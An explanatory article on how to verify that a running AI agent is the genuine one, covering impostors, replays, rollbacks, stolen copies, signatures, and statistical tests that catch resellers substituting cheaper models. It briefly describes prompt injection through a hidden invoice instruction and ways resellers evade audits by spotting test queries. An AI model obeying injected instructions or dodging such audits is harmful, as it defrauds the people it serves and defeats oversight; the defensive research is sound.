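# Verifying that a running AI system is the genuine one: impostors, replays and unauthorised copies

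## What does it mean for a running AI system to be the genuine one?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out through other software, for example by sending messages, editing files or moving money. Organisations now give such agents access to bank accounts, databases and machines, so every system that receives a request from an agent must check whether the program asking is the one the organisation authorised. Security engineers divide the work into identification, which gives the agent a name, authentication, which checks the sender's right to use that name, and authorisation, which determines what the holder of the name may do. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat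 all of this as unsettled for AI agents and put questions to industry, down to which metadata an agent's identity should contain.

Suppose a furniture maker runs a purchasing agent. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders, and may pay any supplier on an approved list up to 5,000 euros per invoice. It has no direct access to the bank account, so it sends each request to another company's payment service, which must check the request before releasing money. Yesterday the agent paid a timber merchant 4,200 euros. This morning another request for 4,200 euros arrives in the agent's name.

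A request sent under an agent's name may well come from that agent, but it could also come from an attacker running a different model on a rented server. An attacker could also have recorded the agent's approved request from yesterday and sent it again, or copied the entire agent, with its model, instructions, memory and keys, and started the copy on another machine.

Companies are already testing similar arrangements. In October 2026, Visa began a pilot with BILL and Billtrust, two firms that handle business invoices, in which agents start and complete payments without human authentication (Business Standard, *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*, 2026). Billtrust must authenticate the agent through a Visa protocol before BILL can complete the payment (Daly, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, 2026). Daly also describes a test by Kinexys,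 the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, with an agent that managed a euro account for the Korean card company Hyundai Card. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority, and compared each request with a digitally signed mandate. Kinexys's own agent then executed the trade, passed it to a human or refused it. Kinexys needed several checks because "the agent's identity" can mean several things, and an agent can be genuine in one sense but not in another.

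### Four things called identity

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, separates four levels of identity: the model, the agent, the running instance (called the "workload") and the delegated authority.

The model consists of the weights, which are billions of numbers produced by training, and the architecture that computes with them. Many companies rent the same model from the same provider, and as Otsuka and colleagues point out, two deployments of the same weights share one model-level identity even if they behave differently. A check on the model alone would therefore show only that the 4,200-euro request came from someone who uses that model. Conversely, if the hosting provider substitutes a cheaper model without telling anyone, the purchasing agent keeps its instructions, keys and mandate, but a model that the furniture maker never approved reads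 the invoices.

The agent is the model as set up for a particular job. It includes the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tools the model can call, its accumulated memory, and its credentials. All of these can change, and Otsuka and colleagues locate most identity-related vulnerabilities here. Suppose the timber merchant's next invoice contains hidden text instructing any AI reader to send the money to a new account. This is called prompt injection. If it works, the agent follows the attacker's instructions, but its weights, key and process are unchanged and every cryptographic check still passes. Otsuka and colleagues count this as a gap in identity. It seems cleaner to treat it as a different problem, because the hijacked agent is still the one the company authorised, and the company needs defences other than an identity check to catch it.

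An instance is one running execution, with its own process, context and connections. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, defines it similarly and adds that an instance typically belongs to a particular task or conversation. One configuration can run as thousands of instances at once. An unapproved instance can cause problems even when nobody intends a crime. For example, an engineer at the furniture maker might start a second instance on a laptop while debugging, using the live keys. The model and agent are the right ones and the mandate covers the purchase, but nobody approved that process, and if both instances handle the same invoice, the merchant receives the money twice.

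Authority is the permission that a person or organisation has given the agent. The purchasing agent's mandate is to buy from approved suppliers and spend at most 5,000 euros. If the finance director withdraws that mandate, the payment service should refuse the agent's request, even though the model, the agent and the instance are all unchanged. Authority differs in kind from these three, because any of them can carry a grant of authority, and the grant has to lead back to someone with legal standing, which no AI system has. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority that is passed along. When the purchasing agent hands part of its job to a helper agent, the helper's permissions should be narrower than its own, or at most equal.

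Proposals differ on which level matters most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that recent research has converged on delegated authority as the central element. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) asks for a fuller record: the instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, the scope and duration of its permissions, and enough evidence to reconstruct its actions later. It does not list the model. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, includes a design in which the agent's identity token has fields for model, provider and version. These fields record what the token's issuer believed, so they do not prove which weights are running.

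Ordinary practice is much cruder than any of these proposals. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% gave them shared API keys, which are secret strings that a program sends with its requests. If ten agents share one key, the payment service cannot identify which agent sent a request, let alone which instance of that agent.

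### Impostors, replays, restored instances and copies

In February 2026 Ami Luttwak, co-founder of the security company Wiz, told Fortune (2026) that there was "definitely no definition for an authentic AI". For the narrower purpose of checking a request, a genuine instance can be defined as one that the responsible party authorised and that still holds the standing it was given. The verifier is whoever checks the claim to be genuine, here the payment service. The check takes place at a trust boundary, the line around the machines, people and programs that an organisation has decided to trust. The furniture maker and the payment service have separate boundaries, so each request crosses both, and a message that was safe to believe inside the furniture maker's boundary needs proof at the payment service's.

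An impostor is a different system that claims the genuine one's identity. If the verifier checks only a credential, the impostor need not resemble the original at all. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left its main database open to anyone who found a single key in the website's code. The database held an API key for every registered agent, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* concluded that an attacker could use these keys to impersonate any agent on the platform. Fortune reported that around 1.5 million bot credentials were exposed.

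A replay is the reuse of recorded messages, credentials or evidence that were once genuine. An attacker who resends yesterday's request may not be running any AI system at all. The agent's name, the amount and the approval in the request are all authentic, but a day old.

A restored instance is one restarted from an earlier saved state. Operators do this constantly so that an agent that crashes after three hours of work does not have to begin again. Doing it to deceive a verifier is a rollback. Restoring the state resets the agent's memory but does not undo its actions in the outside world. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Safe to Resume?* that an attacker can exploit this without touching the saved file. They used an invoice workflow built with LangGraph, a popular framework for agents. A user approves an invoice, and the framework saves the state as approved but not yet paid. The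 agent pays, then fetches the receipt from a server that the attacker controls, and the attacker uses the response to make the step fail. The framework restores the saved state, in which the payment has not happened, and the agent pays again under the same approval.

A payment service that remembers reference numbers can reject a replayed request because it is identical to the original, but a restored agent writes a new request. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, had an agent make a bank transfer with a random reference number, crashed it after the transfer and restored it. The agent generated a new reference, and the simulated bank accepted a second transfer. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without. They also restored an agent to the moment just after a manager had granted it a single-use approval. The agent had already used the approval,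 but after the restore it held the approval again and had no record of using it. A server that checked only the approval's signature accepted it both times they tried, while a server that kept its own list of used approvals refused it. The trials were few and used one model, but the cause is general, because restoring an agent to an earlier state can also restore its memory of a permission that has since ended.

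An unauthorised copy is a duplicate of the model, or of the whole agent, that runs without approval. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, found that ordinary data-stealing malware had stolen the files of someone's OpenClaw assistant, an agent that runs on a personal computer (The Hacker News, February 2026). The thief obtained an access token, the private key the device uses to sign messages, the file that sets out the agent's character and limits, and its memory files. Hudson Rock documented no later use of these files, but they are most of what an attacker would need to run a copy of the agent. If an agent rents its model from a commercial provider, a thief can rent the same one instead of stealing the weights.

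Copies also arise from legitimate tools. E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated environments, lets a developer save an environment with its memory and running programs. Wu and colleagues note that one such snapshot can start several new environments while the original keeps running. If the furniture maker restores its purchasing agent this way and the old instance has not actually stopped, the company has two purchasing agents running.

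If the copy is exact, the payment service cannot tell which process is genuine by examining the two. Asking them questions will not help, because identical systems in identical conditions have the same answers to give. The difference is that the company started one process and not the other. It could approve the second tomorrow, or withdraw approval from the first, without changing the weights. Because authorisation depends on the company's permission, a verifier has to look for evidence outside the copied material, and most such evidence is cryptographic.

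### The cryptography in brief

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and it is infeasible to construct another file with the same hash. Comparing hashes therefore confirms that two sets of weights are identical without transferring hundreds of gigabytes. A stolen copy has the same hash as the original, so this comparison cannot tell them apart.

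A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. NIST defines the two as performing complementary operations, such as creating and verifying a signature. To sign a message *m*, the purchasing agent computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

and sends *m* and *s* together. The payment service computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that message. Someone who alters 4,200 euros to 4,900 on the way breaks the signature, and with a sound scheme the public key is no help in forging a new one. The glossary from NIST notes a limit that is easy to overlook: a digital signature protects authenticity and integrity but gives no protection against replay. Yesterday's signed request still verifies today.

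A public key is only a number, so the payment service has to learn whose it is. It can learn this from a certificate, a short document that binds the key to a name, usually until an expiry date. The certificate is signed by an authority whose own public key the service already trusts. Its reliability depends on the checks the authority made before signing it.

Challenge and response protects against a replayed recording. The payment service generates a nonce, a single-use random number, and sends it to the agent. The agent signs the nonce together with the details of the payment. The service then checks the signature against the public key in the certificate and confirms that the signed nonce is the one it just sent. NIST describes the general form, in which the claimant combines the challenge with a secret to generate the response. With a 128-bit nonce, the chance that an old answer fits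 a new challenge is one in 2¹²⁸, or about one in 3 × 10³⁸.

| Sender of the 4,200-euro request | Signature on the request | Signature on a fresh nonce |
|---|---|---|
| Different model without the private key | fails | fails |
| Recording of yesterday's request | passes | fails |
| Full copy that includes the private key | passes | passes |

The full copy passes because the protocol tests only the ability to use the private key. If the key is a file on the agent's disk, as it was on the OpenClaw user's computer, whoever copies the disk can use it too.

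### Bodies, devices and software

Passwords have the same weakness, and human identity systems address it with physical things. In the usual scheme, which Otsuka and colleagues set out, a person proves identity by something they are (a fingerprint), something they have (a device) or something they know (a secret). All three lead back to a single body that persists between sessions and is hard to clone. A thief with a stolen passport does not have the face in the photograph. A bank card holds its key in a chip designed never to release it, so a thief generally has to take the card, and the owner can notice that it is gone. Copying the purchasing agent, however, leaves the original in place and still paying invoices, so the furniture maker may not notice.

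An agent has no body, and an operator can make unlimited copies of a container image (a packaged program), a saved model or an API key, with no cryptographic difference between the copies. Many instances last for only one task and keep no memory afterwards. Otsuka and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour can't identify it either, because the same prompt may lead to different actions on different runs. This is true for telling instances apart but too strong for telling models apart, because patterns over many outputs do carry information about which model produced them.

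An agent's identity can be tied to the machine it runs on, which can have a chip that guards a key as a bank card does. Google Cloud's service for running agents already binds each agent's identity to a trusted runtime environment, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, so that credentials stolen from it do not work elsewhere. But a tie to hardware identifies the agent only through its machine. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) objects that permanently tying identity to a device, a network address or a model instance makes it depend on temporary conditions. If a cloud provider moves the purchasing agent to another server overnight, the furniture maker still wants it to count as the same agent. Otsuka and colleagues add that protected hardware makes cloning harder but not impossible, since an operator can set up the same protected environment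 on many machines. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues left open whether agent identities should be tied to hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce this.

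## Can a system's answers show that a different model is responding?

A valid signature shows that the sender can use the purchasing agent's key, but not which model read the invoice. The furniture maker rents its model, so the weights run on another company's machines. It may also buy through a reseller, which can charge for an expensive model while running a cheap one. The furniture maker receives only text, so any check it makes on its own has to start from the text.

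Asking the model for its name is the obvious check, but it can reject the genuine model and accept a substitute. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave its name as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, so an honest seller of DeepSeek would often fail the check. A dishonest seller could pass it by adding a line to the system prompt, which made every substitute Tian tried give the name of the model it was replacing.

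Labels that the provider attaches to an answer are not much better evidence of which model responded. OpenAI has returned a code called system_fingerprint with some responses, and its documentation describes the code as identifying the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. Each name, including dated versions that researchers treat as fixed, returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. A reseller could also forge the label.

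### Comparing many answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the surrounding software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Two models assign different probabilities, and over many answers these differences form a pattern called the model fingerprint.

To test whether a different model is responding, an auditor first collects reference answers from a source it trusts, usually the developer's own service. It then puts the same questions to the suspect service, measures how far apart the two sets of answers are, and compares the result with a threshold. Two samples from the same model also differ a little, so the auditor chooses the threshold by comparing the genuine model with itself.

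Suppose the question is "Flip a coin, answer in one word". The genuine model answers "heads" with probability 0.50 and the substitute with probability 0.55. After *n* queries, the expected number of heads is 0.50*n* or 0.55*n*, and in both cases the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5√*n*. If the auditor will accept a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider and a 5% risk of missing a dishonest one, the threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations above the first expected count and 1.645 below the second. The gap between the two counts must therefore be

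0.05*n* = 2 × 1.645 × 0.5√*n*

which gives √*n* ≈ 32.9 and *n* ≈ 1,080. Out of 1,080 answers, the genuine model should give about 540 heads and the substitute about 594, so the auditor raises an alarm above 567.

The number of queries grows with the inverse square of the difference between the models:

| "Heads" from the genuine model | "Heads" from the substitute | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
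| 0.50 | 0.75 | 38 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 265 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 1,080 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 27,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.501 | 2.7 million |

If there is no difference, no number of queries is enough. The table also assumes that the auditor knows the genuine model's figure of 0.50 exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from reference answers, it needs roughly 2,150 queries to each service instead of 1,080.

A reseller can make the auditor's work harder by sending only some requests to the substitute. If it sends one in ten, the overall probability of "heads" is 0.505, and the auditor needs about 108,000 queries. Practical tests need far fewer because they use many questions and look for ones on which the models differ greatly.

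### What resellers were serving

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) audited "shadow APIs". These services sell access to well-known models, including in countries that the developers do not serve, without disclosing where they send the requests. The audit, led from CISPA, a German centre for information security, identified 17 of these services, used in 187 academic papers. Fifteen of the 17 operators were individuals with no verifiable identity.

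Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services closely, with eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses that each offer one model). Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into a list of numbers and finds the closest model in a reference database. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest model was not the one advertised. At three more, the closest model was the advertised one, but the answers were unusually far from the reference.

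Zhang and colleagues measured LLMmap's error rate on six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a different one. LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine endpoints in 3% of checks and missed the substituted ones in 5%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one of 24 genuine endpoints, so error alone is unlikely to explain the 11 it flagged in the audit. The test was fairly easy, though, because it reused substitutions that LLMmap had already reported in the audit.

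The evidence that the services were not running the advertised model is stronger than the evidence about which model they were running. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose closest match was GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The match was loose, at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, while the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own reference. Both services also scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, far better than one would expect from a model with nine billion parameters. A tool that looks for the closest entry in a database will always find one, even if the true model is missing from it. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match "supports but does not prove backend identity".

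A system can also pass an identity test while performing worse than the genuine service. LLMmap correctly recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, against 83.82% at Google's own service. The audit suggests that the services may have run the genuine model but shortened or switched off its reasoning step to save money. A furniture maker whose agent misreads invoices for this reason has still been cheated, but a test of the model's identity would not reveal it.

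### Random numbers as a fingerprint

When language models are asked to choose at random, they tend to favour particular answers, and these differ from model to model. Asked thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) presents a test based on these differences. It has ten tasks, such as naming a number, a colour, an animal or a city, each given in four languages. Bruckner ran the test on 165 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. Collecting all 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

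Bruckner compares two sets of answers by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. On a typical question, two samples from the same model differed by 0.075 and samples from different models by 0.489. With all forty questions, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight questions and about 120 queries, the rate was 10.6%.

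An error rate of 7.3% is good for the price but too high to justify an accusation. If one endpoint in fifty were dishonest, about four out of five alarms would be false. Bruckner also measured this rate by comparing samples collected in the same way through the same mix of providers. When the reference came from a different provider, the test was worse at separating genuine models from impostors. In 10 of 34 cases, the same model from two providers looked like two different models, and Bruckner lists innocent causes such as compressed or updated weights. The study also leaves out models that always reason before they answer, because the method needs the first token a model produces.

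### When only some requests go to the substitute

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a test that also uses random numbers and strings but is aimed at resellers who cheat on a fraction of requests. The auditor first runs a small trial on known models, uses the results to calculate how many queries the audit will need, and fixes that number before querying the suspected reseller.

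The number depends on whether the substitute has a "tell", an answer that the genuine model almost never gives. Suppose a fraction ε of requests goes to the substitute, and the substitute shows a tell in a fraction *q* of its answers. To miss the fraud with probability at most δ, the auditor needs about

*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*)

queries. For a substitute that gets one request in ten and shows a tell in half its answers, a 5% risk of a miss takes 60 queries. In the coin example, where both models give both answers, the same one-in-ten fraud took 108,000. Without a tell, halving the substitute's share quadruples the work, whereas with one it only doubles it.

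On 17 commercial models, a typical pair followed the rule that needs fewer queries: about 8 when the substitute got 40% of requests, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. Those figures measure how well the scores separate honest from dishonest streams. The version of IRIS meant for actual use needs more queries because it allows fewer false alarms. With 80 queries and a 30% share, it detected the substitute 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases, and it estimated the share to within about 0.04. These results cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The other 54 were too hard to separate, many of them because the two models were closely related, and a reseller might well choose a cheaper relative of a newer model as the substitute. The mixed streams were also artificial, assembled from real answers.

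IRIS also found differences between 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model, so an auditor has to decide which differences are legitimate. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. An honest provider may change the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), penalise repeated words or add a system prompt, and all of these change the text.

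API-TAIL requires a copy of the advertised model's weights. The auditor sends ordinary prompts, runs each returned answer through its own copy, and computes how surprising every token is. The score of an answer is

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²

Here *s* is the surprise of the returned token (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H* is the surprise the model would produce on average at that position, σ² is the variance of that surprise, and the sums run over all tokens in the answer. A provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor chooses the single temperature that brings the batch's total closest to zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. The provider fails if that count is higher than honest copies of the model produce under 16 to 19 different settings.

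At 26 honest endpoints, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute answered one in ten of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. Two older tests detected no substitution on short answers once Mei and colleagues had calibrated them to tolerate the same honest settings. This tolerance is necessary, because when they left word penalties out of the calibration, API-TAIL flagged the model developer's own service in 26.9% of audits.

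Detection was again weakest when the substitute was closely related to the genuine model. Mei and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform. On long answers, they caught the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests, a quarter of which went to the old model.

### Conversations that change hands

All these methods collect reference answers or calibrate thresholds without accounting for what came earlier in a conversation. But an agent that works through a stack of invoices builds up a long history, which the client resends with every request, so late turns cost the most. Tian calculated that the last four turns of an eight-turn conversation account for 79% of the input tokens. A reseller that uses the genuine model for the first four turns and a cheaper one afterwards saves 52–61% of the bill.

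Such a handoff also makes the substitute harder to detect. Tian trained a classifier to recognise models by their writing and set it to wrongly flag about 5% of genuine replies. When DeepSeek replaced Claude Sonnet 5.5 for a whole conversation, the detection rate was 97%, but when DeepSeek took over after four turns by Sonnet, it fell to 72%. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, as the substitute, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. The drop was smaller when the genuine model was GPT-6.1 Sol and the substitute was DeepSeek, from 98% to 92%.

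Tian traced the cause by rewriting the earlier turns and leaving the next question unchanged. When another model paraphrased the history, much of the disguise disappeared. When the history was rewritten in the style of a third model, the substitute's reply became more like that model's. The substitute was therefore continuing the conversation's style rather than copying its phrases, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences also occurred in the history. Training the classifier on conversations with handoffs raised the detection of DeepSeek to 0.83, but did not improve detection of MiniMax M3, which was missing from the training data.

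Random-number questions still exposed every substitute, before and after a handoff. But a long history also changes the genuine model's random numbers. When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of cases in a new conversation, but 7 in 77% of cases late in a long one. An auditor whose references come from new conversations would therefore accuse an honest provider of substituting another model in every long session with Gemma, and in 28% of those with Claude Sonnet. For each of the nine models Tian tried, a standard test for equal distributions wrongly rejected the genuine model in at least 55% of repetitions.

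Resellers can also learn to spot audit questions. Tian trained a simple filter that recognised 98% of them, including requests for random numbers, and mistook only 1% of real users' requests for audits. A reseller with such a filter could send audits to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Bruckner argues that a request for a random colour looks like ordinary traffic and that an auditor can reword it endlessly, but did not test rewordings. In Tian's tests, questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge were much harder to filter and rarely led to an honest model being flagged, but they must be prepared for each model, and this preparation failed for one of the models tested. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that no test by questioning can defeat a provider that has tuned its system to the questions.

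### Comparing answers to the same history

Tian's remedy, LINEUP, takes its references from the conversation under audit. When the reseller returns a reply, the auditor sends the identical history and question to the developer's official service *m* times. A scoring function, such as the classifier's estimate that the claimed model wrote the text, then ranks the reseller's reply among the *m* official ones:

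*u* = (*a* + *V*(*b* + 1)) / (*m* + 1)

In this formula, *a* is the number of official replies that score lower than the reseller's, *b* is the number that score exactly the same, and *V* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the reseller used the genuine model with the same settings, its reply is one of *m* + 1 interchangeable replies, so *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds for any conversation and any scoring function, though a poor scoring function makes the test worse at catching substitute models.

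One turn is not enough to detect a substitute reliably. With four official replies, a reseller's reply that scores below all of them gives a *u* somewhere between 0 and 0.2, so it falls under the usual 0.05 limit only a quarter of the time. LINEUP therefore combines several turns using Fisher's statistic, −2 Σ ln *u*. For four turns, this exceeds 15.5 in only 5% of conversations with the genuine model. A substitute that scores lowest every time, with *u* around 0.1, reaches about 18.4 and fails the test, while the genuine model, with *u* around 0.5, gets about 5.5.

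Tian tested LINEUP on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with six pairs of genuine model and substitute, having fixed the hypotheses beforehand. The false-positive rate was 0.056, and the detection rate after four turns was 0.81. The sixteen official replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The classifier alone did almost as well (0.77) when Tian calibrated it on honest conversations from the same time and with the same settings, but auditors rarely have such conversations. LINEUP's main benefit is therefore controlling false alarms without them.

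The official replies have to be recent. In an earlier trial Tian collected them two to four days late, and LINEUP rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. A reseller that knows the scoring function can generate eight replies and return the most convincing one, which lowered detection from 0.90 to 0.78 in tests on open models. LINEUP also needs official access, if only for an occasional audit, and many customers use a reseller because official access is too expensive or unavailable in their country. Tian studied chat. In a small trial with an agent's instructions and tools, only 1% of replies called a tool, so LINEUP's performance on a working purchasing agent is unknown.

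The payment service cannot use any of these methods well. It receives a supplier's name, an amount and a reference number, which reveal almost nothing about a model's style, and it has no conversation to replay. The tests suit the furniture maker, which can question the model it rents as often as it likes.

### Recomputing the answer

An auditor that holds the model's weights can repeat the calculation instead of only comparing statistics. This is difficult because a language model often gives different answers to the same question. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) separates two causes. One is the random draw used to choose each word. A computer generates these draws from a starting number called a seed, so two machines with the same seed make the same draws. The other is that computers round as they add up long sums, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition,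 which varies with the chip and with how busy the server is.

Token-DiFR removes the first cause and measures what remains. The model gives each possible token *i* a score ℓ, the software adds random noise *g* multiplied by the temperature *T*, and the token with the highest total wins:

*z*(*i*) = ℓ(*i*) + *T* × *g*(*i*)

The verifier feeds the question and the provider's answer through its own copy of the model, generates the same noise from the shared seed, and finds the token that should have the highest total at each position. It then subtracts the total of the token the provider returned, which gives zero if the two tokens are the same. Rounding occasionally produces a small difference even with an honest provider, but over 98% of tokens match exactly. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs. Checking an answer this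 way takes less computation than generating it again, because the model can process a finished text all at once.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on 4-bit quantisation, a common way to save money by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed model is so close to the original that it often produces the same tokens. From 300 tokens of output, Token-DiFR distinguished the two with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the probability that a batch from the compressed model scores as more suspicious than one from the original, so 0.5 would be guesswork. The shared seed matters when the provider adjusts the temperature to hide the compression. Token-DiFR still worked in that case, but a simpler test that checks only the average probability of the returned tokens did little better than guesswork.

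Activation-DiFR needs even less text. While the model runs, the provider records some of its activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, compresses them with a random projection that both sides know, and sends them with the answer. The verifier computes its own version and measures the distance between the two. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999. The two sides need not share the seed for drawing tokens, but the provider has to change its software and send extra data. A provider could still tamper with the answer by writing any text it liked, running that text through the genuine model and sending the resulting activations, which would be valid. This would save no money, since the provider would still have to run the genuine model, so the method still works against a provider that cuts costs.

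Token-DiFR can detect tampering if the verifier knows the provider's seed and its exact procedure for drawing tokens. Without the seed, the verifier can ask for answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Karvonen and colleagues checked five commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model. Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but both used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could also evade this check by behaving honestly only at temperature zero.

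Both methods need the model's weights, so customers can use them only on open models. For a closed model like Claude Sonnet, only the developer or someone it trusts can recompute the answers. Developers have their own reason to do this, because it can also help catch a thief who hides stolen weights in ordinary-looking output.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose a check for providers willing to cooperate. An auditor gets access to each model once, before it goes into service, and uses a secret key to choose a set of words for it. A small addition to the model makes it favour those words in the summary of its reasoning that users see next to the answer. The auditor can then count how often the advertised model's words appear in any summary to test whether that model wrote it, without access to the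 provider's machines. The check covers only the summary, so a provider could write the summary with the advertised model and the answer with a cheaper one. To verify which weights produced the answer, the customer needs evidence from inside the provider's machines, which hardware attestation is meant to supply.

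## Can any question tell an exact copy from the original?

The tests for a substitute model work because different models give different answers. Suppose instead that a thief copies the furniture maker's whole purchasing agent, including its weights, instructions, memory and keys, and starts the copy on a rented server. The payment service can ask as many questions as it likes to find out whether it is dealing with the original or the copy.

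### The best possible verifier

Assume that the two are equally likely. The verifier asks its questions, choosing each one in the light of the earlier answers, and ends up with a transcript *t*. The original produces that transcript with probability *P*(*t*) and the copy with probability *Q*(*t*). The best strategy is to name whichever is more likely to have produced it, and this guess is right with probability

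½ Σ max(*P*(*t*), *Q*(*t*))

where the sum runs over all possible transcripts. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them, so the expression becomes

½ + ½ TV, where TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*t*) − *Q*(*t*)|

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no transcript in common. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) connects this distance with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which every test is sometimes wrong unless the distributions barely overlap.

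In the earlier coin example, one model answered "heads" with probability 0.50 and the other with 0.55. After one question TV is 0.05, so the best verifier is right 52.5% of the time, and further questions improve its chances. Questions don't help with an exact copy, because its first answer has the same distribution as the original's, and so does each later answer given the conversation so far. For example, both instances are equally likely to say yes when asked "Are you the original?" TV is therefore still 0 after a million questions, and a verifier that was 90% confident at the start is still 90% confident.

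Questioning the original and the copy side by side doesn't show which one the company started, because both have the same probability of giving any particular answer to a given question. Their answers will often differ, since each is sampled at random, but this may reveal only that there are two processes.

In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) define a test in which an agent must decide whether it is talking to another instance of itself or to a different agent imitating it. They note that an agent cannot distinguish two instances of itself. It can sometimes detect a different model, however. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude judged correctly 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. But when Gemini could first ask a real Claude even one question, its imitation succeeded every time in this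 small experiment.

### When the two are not quite the same

The total variation distance (TV) is zero only if the two instances have the same weights, context, secrets and sampling settings, and the connection reveals no other difference between them. In practice, some of these conditions usually fail. But a difference is useful only if the verifier knows which version belongs to the genuine instance and the copy cannot reproduce that version.

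| What differs | What the verifier could notice | Why it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, because the thief compressed them | A different pattern of answers | The thief can run the full weights |
| Memory, after the copying | Ignorance of recent events | A restored genuine agent has gaps too |
| Secrets | No valid signature | The thief may have copied the key |
| Sampling settings | More or less varied answers | The thief can use the original settings |
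| Processor | Small rounding differences | The genuine agent may also change machines |
| Timing | Slower or faster replies | A fast copy can wait before replying |
| Network position | An unfamiliar address | The thief can relay messages through a familiar one |

The thief can overcome most of these differences with some effort. The exception is a secret that the thief did not get, because waiting, relaying messages or changing settings will not produce it.

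### Passwords, hidden secrets, memories and habits

The furniture maker could put a password in the agent's system prompt and have the payment service ask for it. This stops a different model that has never seen the password. Mitropolsky and colleagues use the same method in a proof, where an agent asks for a password stored in its own configuration and can therefore recognise every impostor that lacks it. But if the impostor can question a real instance beforehand, it can ask for the password and then imitate the agent perfectly. An exact copy already has the password in its prompt, so it can answer too. Changing the password after every use would help only if the new one reached the original and not the copy, so the furniture maker would first need some other way to tell them apart.

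A secret trained into the weights is harder to extract than one written in the prompt. The developer might train the model to answer a meaningless phrase with a particular sentence, and reading the prompt would not reveal this. But anyone who copies the weights also copies this behaviour, even without knowing it exists.

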